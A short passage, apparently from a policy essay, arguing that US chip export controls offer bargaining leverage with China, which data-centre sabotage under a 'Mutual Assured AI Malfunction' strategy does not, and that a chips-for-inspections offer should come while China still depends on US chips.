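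Chip controls can support a deal if the United States says what China would have to do to get them lifted. Sabotage, on which Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies, offers much less to trade, because the damage to a data centre can't be undone in return for concessions. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) points out that Chinese policymakers have good reason to make the country's chip supply fully independent. If the United States wants to exchange chips for inspections, it should therefore make the offer while China still needs the chips.
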